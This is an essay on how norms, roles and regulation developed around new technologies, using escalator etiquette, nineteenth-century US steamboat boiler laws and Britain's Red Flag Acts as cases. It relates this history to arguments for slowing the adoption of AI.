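# How societies have made new norms and roles for new technologies, and whether AI's adoption can be steered

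## Norms, roles and the problem of timing

When a new machine comes into common use, people have to settle how to behave around it, who will operate and inspect it, and which rules will apply. They settle some of this deliberately, as when a parliament passes a law, but some norms and roles develop without anyone deciding on them. Sociologists and historians have studied the process for about a century. It now has practical importance for artificial intelligence (AI), because people who want AI slowed down often argue that society needs time to develop norms and roles for it. The strength of that argument depends partly on how norms and roles developed for earlier machines, and how long that took.

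On London Underground escalators, for example, people stand on the right and leave the left free for walkers. Traveller's *Why the stand-to-the-right rule on London Underground escalators?* traces the habit to the exits of early escalators, where walkers on the left could step off without cutting through the line of standing passengers. Later escalators let everyone off straight ahead, but the habit stayed. In *The Green Lane Trial*, a report on a later experiment, Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, also credits its "Stand on the Right" campaign with a norm that has "proved very hard to break".

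TfL had reason to break this norm, because few people walk on very tall escalators and much of the left side goes unused. In late 2015 staff at Holborn station asked riders to stand on both sides. According to TfL's *London Underground to pilot new escalator arrangement at Holborn Tube station*, an escalator that normally carried about 2,500 people between 8.30 and 9.30 am carried about 3,250 during the trial. A longer pilot followed in 2016. Harrison, Kukadia and Stoneman (2016), in *Pilot for Standing on Both Sides of Escalators*, again found about 30% more capacity, no statistically significant effect on safety, and a change in behaviour "for the duration of the pilot".

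### What a norm is

A social norm is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) argues that people prefer to conform to a norm on condition that they hold two beliefs. They must believe that enough of their group conforms (an empirical expectation), and that enough of the group thinks they ought to conform and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). If these beliefs change, the behaviour changes, whatever people privately think of the norm.

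A convention requires only that people expect others to follow it and prefer to follow it themselves if others do. Japan Today's *Saitama begins plans to regulate how to use escalators* notes that people on escalators stand on the left in Tokyo and on the right in Osaka. The choice of side is a convention, since either works if everyone makes the same choice. Keeping a lane free is closer to a norm, because somebody who blocks it holds up other people, and riders in a hurry will object. A law differs from both because the state writes it down and specifies whom it binds.

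Bicchieri uses a prisoner's dilemma to show what a norm changes. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from best to worst. A norm of cooperation, with sanctions behind it, alters the ranking:

| Outcome for one player | Without the norm | With the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Second | Best |
| The player defects, the other cooperates | Best | Third |
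| Both defect | Third | Second |
| The player cooperates, the other defects | Worst | Worst |

Without the norm, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up with their third choice. With the norm, each does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and defecting if the other defects. The game now has two stable outcomes, one in which everybody follows the norm and one in which nobody does. Moving from one to the other requires many people to change their expectations at about the same time, which is why an established norm can be hard to change.

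A norm can survive even when most of its followers dislike it. Each person sees the others comply, assumes that they approve, and keeps quiet. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Bicchieri adds that publishing everyone's true opinion may not end the norm, because people must also believe that the others will change and that nobody will punish the first to stop. Unseen Japan cites studies in which about 75% of people prefer to stand on escalators, yet riders there commonly leave one side free for the minority who walk. That doesn't prove pluralistic ignorance (a person can like standing and still approve of the free lane), but pluralistic ignorance could sustain a norm like this.

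### Roles, professions and institutions

A role is a recognised position with its own duties. The Japanese city of Nagoya has created one for escalators. According to Ryall in *Japan's Nagoya city deploys 'Stop and Stand Squad'*, the city pays people to spend six hours a day stopping others from walking on escalators, and some of them wear a huge yellow hand as a backpack.

A profession is an occupation that controls entry, training and standards, and can discipline its members. The Stop and Stand Squad has none of those powers. An institution is a lasting set of rules and the bodies that apply them. Examples include licensing boards, courts and insurers' codes.

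People make all of these by law, campaign, design or habit, and escalator norms have come about in all four ways. The Japanese etiquette grew out of habit, without anyone explicitly teaching it. In London, the design of the escalators favoured standing on the right, and posters then reinforced this. Saitama Prefecture, near Tokyo, turned to law in 2021, and Nagoya did the same in 2023. Under Nagoya's *Ordinance for Promotion of Safer Usage of Escalators*, riders are to stand still on either side.

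Roles can start in the same ways. A statute can require an attendant, a campaign can hire marshals, and a machine with awkward controls needs somebody who knows how to work them. Roles can also form through habit, as when the one person in an office who can fix the printer is soon expected to do it, even though no manager assigned the job.

Professions usually form through a mixture of campaigning, habit, law and design. Practitioners campaign to set themselves apart from amateurs, clients get used to asking for qualifications, and a legislature may then give the practitioners control over licences. The practitioners have a stronger case when a technology's design makes it dangerous or difficult to use. Institutions can form through any one of these routes. A legislature can found one in a day, and a campaign can raise the money for a standards body. Engineers who build a shared standard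 into their equipment need a body to maintain it, and courts and insurers build up codes by habit, one dispute or claim at a time.

### Why the rules come late

In 1922, the American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn gave the best-known account of the delay. He argued that material culture (machines, buildings and goods) changes first, and that the customs, laws and policies people use to live with it change afterwards. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* calls these adjustments "social inventions" and the delay before them cultural lag.

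Ogburn's main test case was industrial accidents. Factory machinery injured workers in large numbers, and the older law left them to sue their employers. In Illinois, barely half of the injured workers who received compensation got it within two years. Automatic compensation, paid for partly by industry, suited the new conditions better. Germany had such a scheme in 1884, so the idea was available long before American states adopted it. Ogburn blamed the delay partly on state legislatures meeting only every two years, and partly on the workers who needed the change being only one part of the society that had to approve it.

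Measuring a lag requires deciding when the change should have happened. Ogburn judged American forest conservation to be at least 25 years late, but he counted from the date when he thought it should have begun. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* records that critics attacked the concept of lag as subjective, and attributes part of its appeal to the fact that it let social scientists take sides while looking impartial.

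A deeper objection is that cultural lag treats technology as the cause of change and society as responding to it, though Ogburn allowed for exceptions. The historian G. Pascal Zachary finds the same assumption in current talk about AI. In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), Zachary complains that politicians such as the US senator Bernie Sanders describe AI as an independent force acting on people. On that view, the most anyone can do is put up guardrails, and the discussion leaves out how AI is designed.

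The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argue in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984) that social groups decide what an artefact is for. Their main example is the bicycle. The "young men of means and nerve" who rode the high-wheeled Ordinary saw the machine as being for sport. Women were not supposed to ride it, but they were allowed tricycles. Anti-cyclists threw stones and pushed sticks into the wheels. Each group had its own problems with the machine, and the possible solutions included new designs, court rulings and changed attitudes to women in trousers. On their account, the low-wheeled safety bicycle came out of nineteen years of such conflict, beginning in 1879, rather than a single invention in 1884.

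Klein and Kleinman argue in *The Social Construction of Technology* that a technology's winning design could have been different, because several designs were possible. In *Street Rivals*, Norton (2007) applies the same method to the dispute over what city streets are for, in which motorists used the word "jaywalker" against pedestrians.

*The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* faults the theory for saying too little about the groups that do the explaining and for separating a technology's development from its wider social setting. The political theorist Langdon Winner, whom Zachary quotes, granted that such ideas help to reconstruct past choices but found them "distinctly impotent" for present ones. The history of the bicycle partly supports Winner, because listing the groups and their opinions would not have told anybody in 1890 who was right about air tyres. When the tyres appeared,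 some engineers thought they would cure vibration, while others thought they would slip on mud. One reviewer of a cycle exhibition thought their ugliness alone would keep them out of general use.

That ignorance is half of the problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, people can change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge put it (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. That embedding also makes the technology expensive to alter.

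Cultural lag and the Collingridge dilemma call for different remedies. The remedy for lag is for legislators and professions to move faster, or for the technology to come more slowly. Speed alone won't resolve the Collingridge dilemma, because the people in charge don't yet know what to do. Collingridge's own advice keeps mistakes correctable. As Genus and Stirling summarise it, he recommended keeping several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure.

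The difference matters for any proposal to delay a technology. A delay can help a slow legislature catch up, if the legislature uses the time. It helps less with Collingridge's problem where the harm becomes known mainly through use, though small trials are a partial solution. Waiting is also more valuable where a society could not stop using the technology after learning of the harm, a condition economists model as irreversibility.

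### Development, release and adoption

"Slowing a technology" can mean slowing its development (building it), its release (making it available) or its adoption (people using it). One can be slowed without the others. A company can keep a machine off the market while still improving it in the laboratory. A city can ban a machine from its streets while shops still sell it. Stopping work on the next version doesn't stop people from using the version they already own.

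Invention and implementation also typically run on different schedules without any policy. Brookings' *Putting on the brakes* attributes this partly to the time firms need to reorganise and partly to people's objections. When Waymo tried self-driving vehicles in Phoenix, some residents attacked and vandalised them, much as villagers had once attacked bicycles. Such resistance affects adoption first, and engineers may keep developing the vehicle regardless.

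### Telling steering from chance

Steering is deliberate action by an identifiable group to shape how a technology is used. Cases as far apart as steam boilers and AI models become comparable when the same five questions go to each of them:

1. Who acted?
2. When did they act, relative to mass adoption?
3. What instrument did they use?
4. What was the measured result?
5. Could anyone undo the result?

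Nagoya acted late to stop people walking on escalators. The custom of leaving one side free was already decades old when the city's ordinance requiring riders to stand still took effect in 2023, though Kyodo News dates posters and announcements there to 2004. The ordinance carries no penalties, but Tokyo Weekender reports a later survey in which 93.3% of riders stood still. The council could repeal the ordinance at any time, and riders might keep standing out of habit. They might also start walking again while it is still in force, as Unseen Japan reports people in Saitama were doing a year after a similar ordinance began there.

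It is harder to say whether Nagoya's officials caused that 93.3%. As Bicchieri points out, the function a norm comes to serve does not explain how it began, so a norm's usefulness does not prove that somebody planned it. A claim of steering needs a named actor with a stated aim, a dated action, and an outcome that differs from what happened where nobody acted. Nagoya has the actor, the aim and the date, but the survey figure alone offers no comparison. If three quarters of people prefer standing anyway, 93.3% is weaker evidence of the city's influence than it looks. Elevator World's *Japanese City Creates Initiative to Discourage Walking on Escalators* describes a better test that the city set up, with posters at some escalators and none at others, so that researchers could compare how people behaved.

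By September 2017 TfL had covered part of a platform at King's Cross with green vinyl, leading up to each train door, and told passengers not to wait on it. The Green Lane trial aimed to create a norm for platforms as clear as the one for escalators. TfL compared the number of people standing in front of the doors with the number standing beside them. The margin in favour of standing beside the doors rose from 3% to 28% within 24 days, dipped to 12%, recovered to 29%, and dropped to 7.5% when TfL removed the vinyl. This is decent evidence of steering, because the margin rose after the vinyl was laid and fell after it was removed.

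Trains spent an average of 46.50 seconds at the platform before the trial, 46.02 during it and 45.94 afterwards. TfL concluded that the trial had significantly improved this figure, but the average kept falling after the vinyl was removed, so the fall is poor evidence that the vinyl worked. TfL's report also includes what it calls an independent analysis, by Kingsley Offiaeli and Firat Yaman, although Offiaeli worked for TfL as well as studying at City, University of London. They estimated that waiting time fell by between 0 and 8.7%, depending on what they assumed would have happened at an unmarked platform.

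## Steam boilers: inspectors and licensed engineers after the explosions

The United States began regulating private industry for safety because steamboat boilers kept exploding. The first deadly explosion came in 1816, aboard the *Washington* on the Ohio River. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852. The historian John G. Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), described an unregulated system that failed and gave way to increasingly enlightened federal rules. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, dispute that the unregulated system failed, arguing that steamboat travel was getting safer long before any effective regulation.

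### Why boilers burst, and why owners let them

Steam pushes outwards on the shell of a boiler. The stress in the metal equals the pressure multiplied by the boiler's radius and divided by the thickness of the plate. A typical boiler on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries) was 42 inches across, with iron plates a quarter of an inch thick. At a steam pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, the stress in those plates is 9,240 pounds per square inch. Sound, cold iron can bear several times that, but iron is far weaker when red-hot, and the stress doubles if corrosion eats away half the plate's thickness. When the shell tears, the water inside, which is well above its normal boiling point, flashes into steam and expands violently.

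Most steamboat explosions happened at or near docks. Langlois and colleagues explain that the main engine drove the pumps that fed water to the boilers, so the pumps stopped when the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning to save time on departure, so the water level fell and the exposed metal overheated. Passengers made this worse by crowding to one side at landings, which tilted the boat and drained the higher boilers into the lower ones. In March 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce reported that 19 of 23 explosions on British steamers had occurred while the vessel was stopped or just starting.

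Crews knew from experience that low water was dangerous, but they did not know why. Some engineers had served apprenticeships of only three months. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) describes how designers and operators of early pressure vessels learned largely from accidents, because people built high-pressure boilers before they properly understood them.

Opponents of regulation argued that owners would protect their boats and crews would protect their own lives. The Senate committee replied that owners usually ran their boats through agents, who might think good dividends were the best proof of good management. Insurance also "diminishes [the owners'] hazard, without abating that of the public". Engineers grew so used to danger that they stopped noticing it.

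The courts put little pressure on owners either. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. Boats also often had several owners, each of whom would have received only a fraction of the benefit from supervising an engineer properly. The share of western steamboats with five or more owners fell from nearly a third in 1840 to 14% by 1860, which Langlois and colleagues suggest may have improved safety without any law.

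### The experiments and the law of 1838

Some good remedies were known almost from the start. In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council recommended testing boilers much as gunmakers tested barrels, and fitting two safety valves, one locked so the crew couldn't tamper with it. The state legislature ignored the proposal, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but their laws applied only to travel within each state.

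The Supreme Court made Congress's power over the rivers clear in *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), when it sided with a federally licensed steamboat operator against a monopoly granted by New York. The lawyer Daniel Webster had argued that without federal authority, conflicting local rules would disrupt commerce between states. White (2019) notes in *Blood and Steam* that the federal government nevertheless had little intention of regulating. Many members of Congress did not want to use their power against private owners.

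In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* at Memphis killed about 60 people, and Congress asked the treasury secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Steamboat owners told Ingham's investigators that the matter was none of the government's business. When Ingham learned that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, was already studying explosions, he offered to pay for experiments. The scientist Alexander Dallas Bache estimated that they would cost about $1,500. According to *Invention & Technology*, the federal government had never funded private research before.

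Bache's team built a small glass boiler, so that they could watch the water, and a larger iron one. They then tested the popular theories one at a time:

- Some engineers thought that water injected into an overheated boiler turned instantly into explosive steam. The team found that the pressure fell, and that it fell further when they added more water.
- Rivermen believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler. In a quarry outside Philadelphia, the team raised the pressure gradually and the boiler exploded anyway.
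- Another theory held that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. The experiments ruled this out.
- French law required plugs of an alloy that would melt and release steam if a boiler overheated. The team found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out, changing the alloy and making it less reliable. Bache's solution was to enclose it in a tube.

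A second team measured how heat affected the strength of iron and copper. The institute's reports of 1836 and 1837 recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties.

The findings spread slowly because the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report on explosions. In 1840 the Senate committee still blamed explosions partly on spray that turned instantly into steam, a theory the experiments had contradicted. In 1849 the government finally printed 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the research.

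Congress was also slow to act. Webster quoted a member who wanted the government to "attend to its own business" and let the people attend to theirs. In April 1838, the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati. Estimates of the dead range from 81 to more than 180. The House of Representatives had been holding up a Senate bill, but after the explosion it agreed to act, and the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law in July.

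The Act required an inspection of every steamboat's boilers twice a year but set no test for them to pass. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, and boat owners paid them $5 per inspection. Owners had to employ "experienced and skilful engineers", though nobody examined the engineers' skill. The law relied more on punishment after accidents. A crew member whose negligence killed somebody faced up to ten years' hard labour, and in a lawsuit an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.

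Within two years the Senate committee had found inspectors issuing certificates without boarding the boats, on the captain's word that everything was in order. The committee also thought it was dangerous that the Act required crews to open the safety valve at stops, because opening it without pumping in more water would drain the boiler faster.

### Inspectors, licences and the law of 1852

In August 1852 Congress amended the 1838 law, changing both the boiler test and how inspectors were paid. Each year, inspectors had to fill the boilers of passenger steamers with water and pump it to one and a half times the permitted working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler will usually leak or split under this hydrostatic test without exploding. The Act capped the working pressure of the standard 42-inch boiler at 110 pounds per square inch, which meant testing it at 165. Makers had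 to stamp their iron plates with their name and the quality of the metal. Boats had to be able to supply water to their boilers while stopped, and inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach.

Local inspectors now received salaries of $200 to $2,000 a year, and nine supervising inspectors checked their work. Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year for most boats, but the money went to the customs collector. An inspector who took any unauthorised fee lost the job. Paying inspectors this way removed their reason to please owners, and any scheme for outside testing of AI models has to solve the same problem.

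The Act required steamboat engineers to be licensed. Inspectors examined each applicant's character, habits, knowledge and experience, and issued licences for one year. They could revoke a licence for negligence, subject to appeal, and anyone who hired an unlicensed engineer or worked as one faced a $100 penalty. Pilots came under the same system. Steamboat engineers did not become a full profession, because government inspectors controlled entry, but they had begun to organise. US Deadly Events' *Steamer Edward Bates boiler explosion* reproduces an accident report by a committee of the St. Louis Association of Steamboat Engineers from 1848, four years before federal licensing began.

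Steamboat owners were among those who asked for licensing. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the owners may have faced a prisoner's dilemma: each saved money by hiring an unqualified engineer, but all would have been better off if none did. Licensing could also have shifted the cost of training and selection from the owners to the government and the engineers. But Scientific American's *Action against the New Steamboat Law* reports that captains, pilots and engineers complained in a petition that few boats had the required equipment ready. The magazine replied that every company had had enough time and that the petitioners really wanted the law repealed.

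Engineers had more success resisting the Evans safety guard, an automatic alarm based on a melting alloy. The Treasury promoted it as a safeguard against careless engineers, and hundreds of boats carried it by 1855. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports that engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances" and saw them as an attack on their control of their own machinery. The device apparently did not work well, and by the early 1860s the engineers had forced it out of use, though the inspectorate and the licences survived.

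Congress took 36 years after the first deadly explosion to pass a law that required a real test. Ignorance about the cause explains only part of the delay. The Philadelphia panel proposed a strength test and a locked valve in 1817 without knowing why boilers exploded, and the 1852 Act used both ideas. An inspector can find that a boiler is too weak without a correct theory of steam. Much of the delay therefore looks more like Ogburn's cultural lag than the Collingridge dilemma, though the experiments helped rule out bad theories.

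### Did the laws save lives?

Langlois and colleagues divided explosions and deaths on the western rivers by the number of miles travelled by passengers and crew. Averaging their annual rates over the periods before and after each law took effect gives these figures:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–1852 | 9 | 88 |
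| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

Deaths fell by about 69% after the weak Act of 1838 and by about the same proportion after the strong Act of 1852, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make the two look equally effective. But the explosion rate had already more than halved between 1825–1831 and 1832–1838, before the first Act could have had any effect.

To separate the laws' effects from the existing trend, Langlois and colleagues estimated how explosions changed with time, the age of the fleet and the crowding of boats, then checked for an extra drop after each Act. They found no significant extra drop after the 1838 Act. After the 1852 Act, explosions were about 65% lower and deaths about 83% lower than the other factors would predict. Projecting the earlier trend forward gave 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, when the actual rate was 2.2. By 1860 the projected rate had fallen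 to 3.7, and the actual rate was still 2.2. On these estimates, part of the 1852 Act's effect was to speed up an improvement that would have happened anyway.

This is fairly good evidence that the 1852 Act saved lives, but boat equipment also improved at about the same time. Shortly before the Act, boats widely adopted the "doctor pump", which could feed the boilers while the boat was docked. Better water gauges and stronger boiler ends also came into use. Langlois and colleagues tested for an effect starting in 1848 or 1850 instead and found nothing significant, which suggests that these improvements aren't the whole explanation. They found significant but weaker effects for 1854 and 1856, so the method can't identify the exact year of the change. Comparing these boats with those the Act exempted, such as ferries and tugs, would have been a stronger test.

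Their claim that safety improved steadily from the beginning also overstates the unregulated system's record. Deaths rose from an average of 78 per billion person-miles in 1839–1845 to 98 in 1846–1852. They also suggest that federal research may have improved safety more than regulation did, but their statistical model includes no measure of research, and few people on the rivers saw the Franklin Institute's report before 1849.

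The danger was not extraordinary by later standards. American cars in the mid-1920s killed about 182 people per billion vehicle-miles. That figure is only roughly comparable, and the steamboat figures leave out fires, collisions and sunken trees. White argues that the laws came from fear of sudden, random death and did not mark a wider change in how Americans viewed regulation. The 1838 Act passed less than three months after the *Moselle* exploded, which fits that explanation.

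### The *Sultana*

On 27 April 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis. The boat's legal capacity was 376 people, but it was carrying more than 2,000, most of them Union soldiers released from Confederate prisons. Well over 1,000 died, making it the worst maritime disaster in American history.

Inspectors in St. Louis had passed the boat earlier that month. When a boiler later began to leak, a mechanic at Vicksburg patched it quickly because the captain did not want to wait for a full repair. The 1852 Act provided for local inspectors at only two ports on the Mississippi, St. Louis and New Orleans, and Vicksburg lies between them. The Act required licensed engineers to report defects and made overloading punishable where the boat's certificate limited passenger numbers, but both rules depended on someone being willing to delay a profitable voyage.

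Historians still disagree about whether the patch, low water or the design of the boilers caused the explosion, so we can learn little from the disaster about the pressure test. But it shows that a boat can be damaged, badly repaired and overloaded between tests while its certificate remains valid. Congress passed a further steamboat safety law, *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life*, in 1871, nearly six years after the explosion.

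### Boilers on land

The steamboat laws did not protect people who worked beside factory boilers. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers in Cities* asked whether anybody had ever heard of a person being punished for blowing up scores of fellow citizens. A later article in the magazine, *Boiler Explosions* (1869), argued that gross negligence caused nine-tenths of boiler explosions.

Britain similarly regulated steam on railways and passenger ships but never set up regular state inspection of boilers on land, even though they killed many people and prompted official inquiries (Bartrip 1980, *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*). This may be because any voter or legislator might board a steamboat, while factory boilers mainly threatened workers, who had difficulty getting laws changed, as Ogburn later described.

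Private inspection partly filled the gap. Electric Scotland describes the engineer William Fairbairn's concern about explosions. He helped set up an association in northern England that inspected its members' boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, combined inspection with insurance. This addressed the problem the Senate committee had identified in 1840, that ordinary insurance made an explosion cheaper for the owner. An insurer that would have to pay for the damage had good reason to examine the boiler first and refuse to cover a bad one. But an owner could still run a dangerous boiler without insurance, and the people next door had no say.

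Design World recounts that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), founded in 1880, published a code for testing boilers in 1884, but accidents continued. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and by 1908 the state had legally binding boiler rules. If each state had written its own rules, a manufacturer might have had to build the same boiler in several different ways. The ASME's first Boiler Code, dated 1914 and issued in 1915, offered states a common standard for materials, construction and testing.

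Industry objected to such rules as government interference in a private matter, much as steamboat owners had in the 1830s. The ASME code partly addressed that objection because engineers outside government wrote it, but it became compulsory only where a state adopted it. The first edition appeared 98 years after the explosion on the *Washington*.

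## Britain's Red Flag law: slowing road vehicles by statute

Britain never set up regular state inspection of factory boilers, but Parliament did regulate steam engines on public roads. The Locomotives Act 1865, usually remembered as the Red Flag Act, limited them to 4 miles per hour (mph) in the country and 2 mph in towns, and required somebody to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The Act was aimed at traction engines, the heavy steam engines that hauled waggons and farm machinery, and its supporters included farmers and engine owners. There were no practical cars in 1865, though the Act is often remembered as the law that crippled the British car industry.

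### What the Acts required

By 1860, contractors were moving steam ploughs and threshing engines from farm to farm. The engines could travel by road under their own power, but Parliament had written the law for turnpikes (toll roads) for horses. In the preamble to the *Locomotive Act 1861*, Parliament noted that engines were "likely to become common" and that some local tolls were high enough to keep them off the road. The Act set uniform tolls based on weight and let the home secretary restrict engines wherever local authorities reported danger. Parliament wrote these general rules before most people had met an engine on the road, which was earlier in the technology's spread than the American steamboat laws had come.

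The main limits changed four times in the next 42 years:

| Act | Applied to | Speed limit in the country | Speed limit in towns | People required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | All road locomotives | 10 mph | 5 mph | Two |
| 1865 | All road locomotives | 4 mph | 2 mph | Three, one walking at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag |
| 1878 | Road locomotives in England | 4 mph | 2 mph | Three, one walking at least 20 yards ahead without a flag |
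| 1896 | Vehicles under 3 tons | 14 mph, cut to 12 by regulation | The same | A driver |
| 1903 | Motor cars | 20 mph | 20 mph | A licensed driver |

The 1865 Act required an extra person for an engine pulling more than two waggons. It also banned drivers from sounding the whistle, and generally limited engines to 9 feet wide and 14 tons.

### Why farmers wanted the 1865 Act

The home secretary, Sir George Grey, had used the 1861 power to confine engines to the night in several districts, generally from ten or eleven at night until six or seven in the morning. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Grey told the Commons in April 1865 that local people were pleased but that farmers and engine owners had a reasonable complaint. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines and had farms five miles apart, told the Lords how hard it was to get a machine into a field in the dark. According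 to Hansard, the Earl of Hardwicke said the orders had "almost entirely" stopped a valuable form of haulage.

The 1865 bill, which Hansard lists as regulating locomotives "for agricultural and other purposes", took this power away from the home secretary. In exchange, engine owners accepted lower speeds and a third crew member. Horse-drawn drays and vans went at only three or four mph, so the lower speeds were a smaller concession than they may seem.

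Much of the opposition came from people who thought the bill too lenient. According to Hansard, one MP, Greenwood, asked the Commons to reject it because many roads were too narrow and too weak for engines. In the Lords, the Earl of Carnarvon complained that it removed valuable safeguards. MPs also argued about how far ahead of the engine the man on foot should walk. One wanted him 100 yards ahead, and another replied that he might as well be in the next parish. The Commons voted 90 to 32 for "not more than" 60 yards. Carnarvon pointed out that this would let the man walk five yards ahead, and the final Act said "not less than" 60. Carnarvon was still describing a man who would signal with his hand, so the Lords' committee probably added the flag.

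The debates give little support to the common claim, repeated in *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* (2015), that the Act followed intense lobbying by railways and the operators of horse-drawn carriages. Supporters of the bill talked about farming, and opponents talked about frightened horses, narrow lanes and the cost of repairs. Railway companies may have lobbied in private, but a railway that wanted engines off the roads would have done better to keep the night-only orders.

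### A temporary law that Parliament kept renewing

By 1871 even cautious peers thought the flag was a mistake. A bill from the Earl of Dunmore would have abolished it and allowed 4 mph in towns and 8 mph in the country. Dunmore called the man carrying the flag "a positive nuisance" who frightened horses that might otherwise have passed quietly. The Earl of Morley agreed about the flag but wanted a committee to examine the bill before it went further. According to Hansard, Earl Grey hoped that if the bill failed, the House would refuse to renew the existing Act. The bill did not become law.

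The 1865 Act was temporary, but Parliament renewed it from year to year through a Continuance Act. In 1873 Cawley, the MP for Salford, introduced a bill to replace it, telling the Commons that the law should be clear and permanent. The home secretary, Henry Bruce, agreed that engines had improved but said that no government department could supply the information needed to judge a new law. According to Hansard, Cawley withdrew the bill in return for an inquiry. A select committee then recommended a single Act without an expiry date, and another committee endorsed that advice in 1877.

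Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878. George Sclater-Booth, the minister in charge, told MPs that the flag "did more harm than good", and they voted by 185 to 76 for a clause that moved the third man from the front to the engine's side. Hansard records Beresford Hope's objection that it was more sensible to warn a carriage before it got into trouble than to rescue it afterwards. The final Act put the third man back 20 yards ahead of the engine, without a flag. It kept the speed limits, and let counties charge up to £10 a year for a licence and close their roads to engines for up to eight hours a day.

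The 1865 speed limits still applied to heavy engines long after they had stopped applying to cars. In *Cooper v Hawkins*, a case that began in 1903, the police charged a man with driving a steam locomotive through Aldershot at more than 3 mph. The court held that the limit did not bind a Crown servant driving a Crown engine on Crown business. In 1916, Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* still advised employers to give their drivers the 4 mph and 2 mph rules. The new Irish state made the whole 1865 Act permanent in its *Expiring Laws Act, 1924*.

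### How the law caught light cars

The Acts defined a locomotive by its source of power, and the courts applied the definition to any vehicle not propelled by a horse or a person's legs. A light petrol car therefore needed three attendants and a £10 licence for each county it was driven in. In June 1895 the minister George Shaw Lefevre told the Commons that this "practically prohibited" vehicles that were already common in Paris. According to Hansard, a petrol car had just averaged 15 mph from Paris to Bordeaux, and Shaw Lefevre said that such cars frightened horses no more than ordinary traffic did.

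The government fell soon afterwards, and the next one brought in its own bill. Henry Chaplin, the new minister, called England "greatly behind" other countries and said foreigners held the main patents. Some of the objections were about horses. One Irish MP, Dr Tanner, said a car cost £250 and was bound to break down in a fortnight, and passed on a London cabman's plea to vote against "those blessed autos". More seriously, Henry Hobhouse wanted to restore the original weight limit of two tons, which had doubled to four, and experiment on a small scale first, according to Hansard.

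The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted vehicles under three tons from the older Acts if they gave off no smoke or visible vapour, and required them to carry a bell and, at night, a lamp. It took effect on 14 November 1896, and motorists celebrated with a run from London to Brighton. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) corrects the common belief that the run marked the end of the red flag requirement. Montgomery, in *A red flag for one of motoring's most persistent myths*, notes that the writer St John Nixon was already correcting it in 1957. Even before the run, Chaplin had told MPs that the law still required a red flag, although Parliament had removed that requirement in England eighteen years earlier.

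Motorists widely ignored the 12 mph limit. The Motor Car Act of 1903 raised it to 20 mph and introduced vehicle registration and driving licences, though applicants did not have to pass a test. Campaigners in Cincinnati later tried to stop drivers from speeding there by calling a vote on requiring built-in speed governors in cars.

### Did it cripple the car industry?

The timing gives the claim some support. According to Autocar, Britain in 1895 had perhaps six cars and no manufacturer of its own, and was a decade behind France and Germany. The British Motor Syndicate, the country's first car-manufacturing group, registered as a company in November 1895, five months after Shaw Lefevre introduced the first bill. Its subsidiary, the Daimler Motor Company, followed in January 1896. Investors seem to have waited until they expected the law to change, and they had good reason to, because few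 people would buy a car that had to follow a pedestrian.

But the law can't have delayed cars before there were any. According to the Buchanan Report's *The growth of motor traffic* (1963), the first car to run on British roads was a Benz imported in 1888, and the Acts prevented cars from taking root "for a few years". Counted from 1888, the delay was at most eight years.

An earlier generation of steam carriages had also failed for reasons other than the Acts. In the 1830s some ran regular passenger services at an average of about 12 mph. They faced hostile road trustees and heavy tolls, and the railways then took much of the long-distance traffic. One MP told the Commons in 1877 about a successful steam carriage near Glasgow whose opponents first raised the tolls and then covered the road with broken stone. He said the wheels broke daily until the strain burst a boiler and killed the passengers.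 Such services had long since ended by 1860, a year before the first Locomotive Act.

In an 1877 debate recorded in Hansard, Colonel Chaplin, who wanted to relax the law, cited manufacturers' unanimous testimony that the use of road engines had grown faster in the previous five years than ever before. Wheels and engines had also improved. This evidence from the engine trade contradicts the claim, by a writer Marsden quotes, that the 1865 Act "effectively stopped innovation" in powered road transport for over 25 years.

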